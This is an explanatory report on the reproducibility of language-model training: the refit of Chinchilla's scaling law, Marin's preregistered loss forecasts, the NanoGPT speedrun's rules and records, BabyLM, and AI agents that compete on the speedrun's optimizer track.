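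The same mistake explains why DeepMind's confidence interval was implausibly narrow. The formula implies that the best model size grows as *C* to the power β/(α + β). DeepMind gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this exponent, while the refit gives 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, so its 80% interval is about 50 times wider. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would have needed around 600,000 runs (240 × 50²). DeepMind had estimated the interval by repeating the fit on resampled data, but each repeat also stopped early, close to where it had started, so the results barely varied.

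The recovered data covered only a little over half of DeepMind's runs, and the losses were rounded, so the data alone would leave some doubt, but the authors' confirmation removes most of it. The refit also supports DeepMind's main conclusion, since its best model size of 73 billion parameters is close to Chinchilla's 70 billion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested DeepMind's method under various changes and also confirmed the original guidance.

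### Predicting beyond the fitted runs

Developers mostly want a scaling law for runs larger than any they have tried, where errors grow. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a rival formula, found that the DeepMind formula's prediction errors were three to seven times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it.

The choice of runs also matters. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, warn against fitting a law to runs that all have the same number of tokens per parameter, as many studies do. If *D* is always *k* times *N*, and the two exponents are nearly equal, the formula becomes

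$$L \approx E + \frac{A + B k^{-\alpha}}{N^{\alpha}}$$

The runs then determine the sum *A* + *Bk*⁻ᵅ but barely constrain *A* and *B* separately, so the formula can match every run and still fail for a model trained at another ratio. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) found in simulations that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow beyond the fitted range, even without an error like DeepMind's.

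### Marin: publishing the forecast before the run

A developer who reports that a scaling law predicted a finished run could have adjusted the law after seeing the result. Marin, an open project that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024, tries to rule this out by publishing the predicted loss before training begins. It records every experiment as a public discussion page on GitHub and publishes its code, data, models and training logs. Its full-time engineers now work for the nonprofit Open Athena.

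Marin's earlier runs were less predictable. Its log of the 32-billion-parameter run describes sudden spikes in the loss, although trial runs at 22 and 70 billion parameters had gone smoothly. The team eventually added QK-Norm partway through the run. According to the *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), the project then concentrated on smooth scaling laws and on settings that carry over reliably from small models to large.

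The result was Delphi, a suite of models with compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the card for one of the smaller models, describes how the team fitted a scaling law to small runs and published a forecast for the largest. The largest run's final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which was made with 300 times less compute than the run. By comparison, Olmicro's forecast covered less than one doubling in size.

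Delphi's recipe includes formulas for the settings that Porian and colleagues had to tune by hand. Marin's *About Delphi* lists a correction that lowers the learning rate for longer runs in proportion to (*T*₀/*T*)^0.3, where *T* is the number of training tokens and *T*₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest model, with 25 billion parameters and 628 billion training tokens, this factor is about 0.19.

The release also includes the data behind every figure in the announcement, with a link from each data point to its training log. A group could refit Delphi's law from these data without having to estimate losses from the colors of dots in a figure, as Besiroglu and colleagues did for Chinchilla. It could also use the released code to rebuild the exact training mixture from public datasets.

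Marin forecasts benchmark scores in two steps, because accuracy stays near chance for models trained with fewer than about 10²¹ operations. The scaling law first predicts the probability of the correct answer or, for tests in which the model generates text, bits per byte. A second curve, fitted to other developers' models, then converts these predictions to accuracy.

### How close is "within 1%"?

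Marin's next forecasts were for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Developers therefore give both a total and an active parameter count:

| Run | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi model | 25 billion | 25 billion | 0.6 trillion | 1 × 10²³ | Within 0.2% of forecast |
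| Marin 129B | 129 billion | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 1 × 10²³ | Within 1% |
| Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | Within 1% |
| Marin 535B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Finished November 5, 2026 |

*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a forecast loss of 2.252 for the 129B model, so a 1% error would be about 0.02. Loss changes slowly at this scale, so even a small error can correspond to a large difference in compute. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted formula, with 20 tokens per parameter, the loss at 10²³ operations is about 2.03. Lowering it by 1% would take 1.7 times as much compute, and lowering it by 0.2% about 1.1 times as much. These figures are rough because Marin's data and models are different, but they suggest that the Delphi forecast was very precise, and that a result "within 1%"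 could still come from a recipe noticeably less efficient than predicted.

A forecast's error also looks smaller as a percentage of the loss than as a percentage of the expected change in loss. The same formula predicts that the loss will fall from 2.41 to 2.03 between 1/300 of that compute and the full amount. Delphi's error of 0.2% is about 1% of that drop, and an error of 1% would be about 5% of it.

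### The 535B run

Marin launched its largest run in August 2026 on 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The public record included the architecture, the data and the predicted loss. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team assembled the text for its latest large run from 152 open datasets. The team used over 1,000 small training runs to choose the mixture, and published the results, the list of sources and the processing code.

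According to *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), the team trained four smaller models with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters before the launch and fitted the loss against compute. These runs used about 1% of the compute planned for the full-size model. They also revealed abnormal gradients, which the team fixed by adding a penalty that keeps the model's output scores from growing too large.

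Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) called the forecast a lower bound on performance, because the team planned to improve the model during the run. It gave December 1 as the planned end of pretraining and named Paloma, a benchmark of loss on many kinds of text, as the measure. In early September, Hall reported that the run was in line with the predictions and called it "almost boringly well" behaved.

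*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model finished pretraining on November 5, nearly four weeks early. During the run, the team changed the data mixture and extended the context from 4,000 to 16,000 and then 65,000 tokens, which complicates any comparison of the final loss with the forecast. If the model does better than predicted, a reader has to work out how much of the gain came from the improvements and how much from an error in the scaling law. For example, Dial notes that Snowball's training loss is not directly comparable with the 129B model's because Snowball's training text contained more code, which is easier to predict.

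### What an accurate forecast shows about reproduction

An accurate loss forecast published in advance is good evidence that a recipe behaves predictably for the team that wrote it. However, that team's small and large runs share a codebase and a data pipeline. If the software applies a setting that nobody wrote down, it affects every run in the same way, so the forecast is still accurate, but a second group following the written recipe gets a different loss.

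A faulty setup can also produce a regular pattern. When Porian and colleagues used OpenAI's settings, the best model sizes lay almost exactly on a line, with an R² of 0.998 on one dataset and 0.999 on the other (1 is a perfect fit). The line was as straight as the one they got after all the corrections, but its slope was wrong.

Forecasting loss is a harder test than fitting a straight line through the best model sizes. Porian and colleagues could predict the lowest loss at larger compute budgets by extending a curve from smaller ones, but only when the optimizer was well tuned. They tested their curve by training a 901-million-parameter model with about three times the compute of their largest regular budget, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. They suggest that a predictable loss is a sign of good settings. If so, Marin's accurate forecasts mean that its recipe is probably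 not badly tuned at any model size.

Marin also chose its designs partly for predictability, so its forecasts are weaker evidence about recipes in general. Dial writes that a forecast means something only if the team trusts the architecture to scale, and that a design far from the two earlier mixture-of-experts models could not have relied on their evidence of stability. Small changes can still make training unstable. In one earlier version of the recipe, raising the learning rate of the embeddings by 20% increased the largest gradient spike from about 6 to about 60 times the typical gradient. Another fault, which occurred on GPUs, made part of the last layer collapse in about one step in 10,000, in one run in ten. A group that rewrites the recipe for other software could easily introduce a fault of this kind and would need more than the list of settings to find it.

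The direct test is for another group to train the model again, as Amirkhanyan and colleagues did with Olmo 3. Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that everything needed to reproduce Marin's Snowball model is public. Snowball was the first Marin model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena, but the contributions Feuer describes, including one by Marianna Nezhurina of the open-sci-ref group, were to further training of the finished model.

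Delphi includes pretraining runs small enough for outside groups to repeat. The smallest, at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, would take one GPU about five and a half hours at 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly half the peak speed of an A100. Another group could train several models of this size with different seeds in a few days and compare the losses with Marin's logs. Agreement would show that the written recipe is complete enough to follow at that size. To check the scaling law, the group would have to repeat runs at several budgets, and a single model at 3 × 10²⁰ operations would take the same GPU more than three weeks.

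## The NanoGPT speedrun and BabyLM: comparing methods under fixed rules

To check Marin's Delphi recipe, another group would follow it exactly and compare the loss. In a contest, the organizers fix the training text, the test, and either a target or a budget, and entrants may change almost everything else. Two such contests for small models have run for several years. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun try to reach a set level of performance in the least training time, while BabyLM entrants try to train the best model they can on a set amount of text.

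### The speedrun's target and rules

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy retrained the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Training took 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs and reached a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb. Keller Jordan, one of the developers of the Muon optimizer, turned this into a competition to reach the same loss as fast as possible on the same number of GPUs.

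The loss is an average over the first 10,485,760 tokens of FineWeb's validation text. A loss of 3.28 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about one in 27 (*e*^−3.28, or 3.8%). Entrants may change the architecture and test at any sequence length, as long as the result is a valid probability model of the text.

Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a catalog copy of the project's page from February 2025, lists three rules:

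1. Entrants may not change the sequence of training or validation tokens, although they may cut it into batches as they like.
2. The mean validation loss must be at most 3.28, with enough runs to show this at a significance level of p < 0.01.
3. Entrants may not add extra compiler settings.

Jordan's project added the third rule after record 21, because one compiler setting saved about three seconds of timed training but needed about 25 minutes of untimed preparation. The project also began timing the first ten training steps. Re-timing record 21 under the new rules raised it from 176.0 to 179.8 seconds, with no change to the method. Software versions also affect the times. Record 7 came only from upgrading PyTorch, which cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes.

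The first rule excluded a January 2025 run that used a different tokenizer. This tokenizer nearly halved the vocabulary while keeping the same average number of bytes per token, so the embeddings and last layer needed much less computation. The run took 2.77 minutes, when the official record was about three minutes. The project lists it as a notable attempt, but its loss per token can't be compared with that of the other runs.

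### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's GPT-2 run |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | A faster form of attention over longer sequences |
| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Several changes to attention and Muon |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | Many small changes |
| May 2026 | 81 seconds | A learned correction to attention |
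| October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | A lookup table of short phrases, a new optimizer and other changes |
| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Hints from a much larger table |

By early 2025, the training time had fallen by a factor of 15 and the number of training tokens by a factor of 14, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. So almost all of that speedup came from learning more from each token, not from processing tokens faster.

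METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026. Together, these records made training 31 times as fast. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques for 3.0 and inventions for 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

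These factors depend on the order in which the records came. Muon gets credit for cutting the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a factor of 1.26, but many later records built on it. Order also affected one of the records credited to AI systems. *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system of that name cut the time by 1.6 seconds, from 96.8 to 95.2. When the change entered the official history as record 69, the previous record was already 92.1 seconds, and the change saved only 0.4 seconds. Other contributors had presumably found some of the same savings by then.

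Another AI system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting called window_size. Human contributors had missed this for months. During that time, the published configuration listed a value that had no effect on the run, so even a complete list of settings can be misleading.

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the latest record. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* tokens. While the GPUs train the model, the machine's CPUs process 37 billion tokens of text to build a table of the tokens that most often follow each n-gram. The model receives these tokens as hints and learns how much to rely on them. For example, after "If you prick us, do we not", the table can supply "bleed".

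A model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on passages that appear only one to five times in those 37 billion tokens, such as excerpts from *Moby-Dick*. With hints, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19, so the model gives the correct token a probability of 83% or more on average. But most of the gain comes from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

The hints cut the record time by 83%, slightly more than all the other records since January 2025 combined, but the new time measures something different. The earlier records came from a network that learned from fewer and fewer tokens, while this one combines a network with a table of text that the network mostly never trained on. A lower loss on advertisements also may not raise the model's benchmark scores, so the record is weak evidence about how to train a better small model.

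### Showing that the loss meets the target

Because the loss varies from run to run, a single run at 3.279 doesn't show that the method reliably reaches 3.28. The rule calls for a significance test. If *n* runs have a mean loss of $\bar{L}$ and a standard deviation of *s*, the usual test calculates

$$t = \frac{3.28 - \bar{L}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

The larger *t* is, the less likely it is that a method with a true mean of 3.28 would produce such low losses by chance. Suppose the mean is 3.2785 and the standard deviation is 0.001:

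| Runs | *t* | Needed for p < 0.01 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.35 | 3.75 | Fails |
| 6 | 3.67 | 3.36 | Passes |
| 7 | 3.97 | 3.14 | Passes |

More runs make the estimate of the mean more precise, which raises *t*, and the estimate of the standard deviation more reliable, which lowers the *t* needed for significance.

Actual margins can be much smaller. In May 2026, ten runs of the current record's code on eight H200 GPUs, a newer type than the H100, had a mean loss of 3.2794 and a standard deviation of 0.00145. The mean met the target, but the code would have failed the rule on that machine because its *t* was 1.29, far below the 2.82 needed for ten runs. With the same mean and standard deviation, it would have needed about 36 runs to pass.

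The test covers the loss, not the time. Times also depend on the machine, even with the same type of GPU. Code that the official history lists at 84.4 seconds or less took 85.9 seconds on a rented machine with eight H100s. That gap of at least 1.5 seconds is more than twice the next record's 0.6-second improvement, so a new entry has to run on the same machine as the record it tries to beat.

*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reruns past NanoGPT speedrun submissions on its own eight A100 GPUs before comparing an AI agent's entries with them. It times each run from launch to exit, whereas the official timing excludes compilation. Its times can be compared with one another but not with the official records.

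The rule also can't account for failed attempts. An entrant who tries 100 versions and submits the best one is more likely to pass by luck than one who tries a single version. METR points out that the public history contains only the ideas that worked. Every entrant also tunes on the same validation text, and the three rules don't require testing on any other text. The validation text has more than ten million tokens, so the bias from this is probably small, but nobody can measure it from the records alone.

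### AI agents that reproduce past records

Each record comes with its training code, so the history also provides reproduction problems with known answers. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned 19 of them into a test for AI agents. An agent gets the training script of one record and must reproduce the improvement that led to the next. It may also get a hint in one of three formats, from pseudocode to a description written like a research paper.

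A natural score is the share of the original speedup that the agent recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

For example, record 12 cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. An agent that gets from 7.2 to 6.1 minutes recovers about half of that improvement.

The task resembles an ordinary reproduction from a paper if the agent gets a detailed hint, but otherwise the agent has to reinvent the idea. The reasoning models of 2025 struggled to rebuild the known improvements even with detailed hints, which suggests that a written description often isn't enough for an agent to recover a speed record. It's unclear whether the descriptions or the agents were at fault. A success would also be hard to interpret, because the records and the papers behind them may be in the agent's training data. METR notes that an agent starting from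 the latest record can't have seen the next one, but could have read about the idea elsewhere.

By 2026 AI agents were also competing for new records. METR counts four agent records on the main track up to March 2026, all shared with a human. It rates the agents' ideas as shallow to moderate, but notes that they look much like recent human contributions. It also notes that nobody disclosed how many failed attempts or how much computation the records took.

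### The optimizer track

The speedrun has a separate track for comparing optimizers. All entrants use the same data and model architecture, and may change only the optimizer and closely related settings, such as the initial weights, learning rate and weight decay. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. Muon is the reference optimizer and the usual starting point.

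This removes several of the differences between the Stanford and EPFL optimizer studies, including model size and training text. However, the track does not account for time per step and covers only one short training run.

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a two-week experiment on this track. Two coding agents, one based on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5, worked with little supervision. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. The Claude agent reached the target in 2,930 steps and the GPT agent in 2,950, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

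The agents were good at combining published methods and tuning their settings. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents also sometimes tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, a mistake familiar from the optimizer studies. Prime Intellect suspects that this made them drop promising methods, such as SOAP and Shampoo, too early. Both agents' final recipes used SOAP for part of the model.

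Winning recipes can contain parts that don't help. When Prime Intellect had the Claude agent remove components one at a time and retune some settings, the recipe reached the target loss about 20 steps sooner, which was a third of its final lead over the human baseline. The recipe also used a learning-rate schedule of 3,050 steps, although the loss crossed the target around step 2,920. The agent had tuned the recipe to reach the target early, and the best settings for that differ from those for a complete run.

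Prime Intellect then ran a larger comparison, which Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* introduces. It covers 153 runs with 18 AI models, each using eight H200 GPUs. The table shows some of the results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

| AI model | Steps after one day | Best result, in steps | Days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
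| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, Prime Intellect's agent software | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi's own agent software | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |

Prime Intellect calculates that Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record. Prime Intellect's percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600, so human entrants had also improved a lot since May.

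Fable 5 led Opus 5 by 35 steps after one day and by 194 at the end, but by then it had worked three times as long as Opus 5. Kimi K3 appears twice because two agent programs controlled it, and its results were 44 steps apart. The track's rules make the optimizers comparable, but comparing the agents that design them would require similar rules for time and software.

### Marin's version

Marin runs its own, looser speedrun, in which entrants train on the same FineWeb-Edu text but choose their own model, optimizer and amount of compute. The leaderboard compares each run's loss with the compute it used. An entry advances the state of the art if no other entry reaches as low a loss with as little compute.

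Every entry on the NanoGPT speedrun's main track trains to the same target loss, while Marin's leaderboard includes entries with different budgets. A method that helps only tiny models can do well there at a small budget, but entries with larger budgets will show whether the advantage lasts. However, two entries with different budgets can both be on Marin's frontier, and deciding which method is better then requires a scaling law to connect them.

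### BabyLM

BabyLM began in 2023 as a contest to train language models on small amounts of text. Children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically train on a thousand to ten thousand times as much. The organizers provide a corpus of 100 million words for the Strict track and one of 10 million for the Strict-Small track. Much of the text is transcribed speech, including speech addressed to children. The corpora also contain subtitles, books and simple encyclopedia articles.

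For the first contest, the organizers adapted a copy of EleutherAI's harness into a shared test pipeline. One of its main tests, BLiMP, contains pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. This method needs no prompt, answer letters or extraction rule, so it avoids most of the scoring problems that affected MMLU and GSM8K.

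Models like BERT, which learn to fill in blanks instead of continuing a text, need a different scoring rule because they don't produce the probability of a whole sentence. The software can blank out each token in turn and add up the results:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid \text{all other tokens of } x)$$

This sum is not a true probability, so the organizers can compare the two kinds of model on accuracy but not on loss. Other tests, such as those from GLUE, require teams to train the model further on labelled examples, so the results again depend on the learning rate and the seed.

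BabyLM received more than 30 submissions in 2023. The winners used LTG-BERT, a modified version of BERT, and outperformed models trained on far more text. Training on shorter sequences also worked well, as did training a small model to imitate a larger one. Many teams tried curriculum learning, which presents easy text before hard text. Most attempts failed, though a few gave modest gains. Because so many teams tried the idea on the same data, their results are better evidence than a single negative result would be.

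The winner of the 2024 BabyLM challenge was a model trained both to continue text and to fill in blanks. The best entries changed the training data, the training objective and the architecture. The organizers also found that the average score was strongly related to the compute used in training. BabyLM limits the number of words in the training data but not the number of passes over them, so a team with more GPUs can make more passes or train a larger model. The ranking therefore partly reflects each team's computing budget. Scoring entries separately at each level of compute, as Marin's speedrun does, would help to isolate the effect of the method.

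The 2026 contest keeps the two text budgets and adds a multilingual track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Fixed budgets are harder to define across languages because Chinese text has no spaces between words.

### Do the winning methods work for larger models?

A method that wins a speedrun may be tuned to a model with 124 million parameters, a loss of 3.28 or a run of about 1,400 steps. According to the project's own page, techniques that impose extra structure on the network are unlikely to scale, such as logit softcapping, which limits how large the model's output scores can get.

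Short runs can also make good methods look ineffective. Contributors who tried AdEMAMix on the main track in 2026 saw no gain, and they suspect its slow running average needs far more steps to become useful. In the EPFL study, AdEMAMix did best in most of the longer runs.

Jordan's project scaled up the speedrun code of October 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the HellaSwag score of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's reproduction. The speedrun's target was FineWeb validation loss, not HellaSwag, so the gain did not come only from tuning to that target. But the comparison tested all the techniques together against Karpathy's older recipe, so some of them could have been useless or harmful at the larger size.

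Karpathy has also moved many of the speedrun's improvements into nanochat, a program for training small chat models. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's report that nanochat now beats the original GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 benchmarks, after about three hours and $73 of training. OpenAI's 2019 run would have cost about $43,000. This again shows that the methods can improve more than one loss figure. The speedrun doesn't account for all of the 600-fold saving, because GPUs and software have also improved since 2019.

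Muon is the clearest case of a speedrun method that spread to much larger models. According to METR, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. Their adoption doesn't show how much Muon helped. The Stanford group measured a speedup of only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

METR cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. On this view, a speedrun is useful for finding candidates, which then need to be tested on larger models to see whether their advantage lasts or grows. The speedrun's medium track allows a first check at nearly three times the size. It starts from a GPT-2 model with about 350 million parameters and has a target loss of 2.92.

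The newest records are also harder to reuse than older ones. PyTorch's developers adapted a record from August 2025 to run on one GPU for their own performance tests. They chose that record because, according to *Add a single GPU variant of modded-nanogpt to torchbench*, later ones require users to build additional software first.
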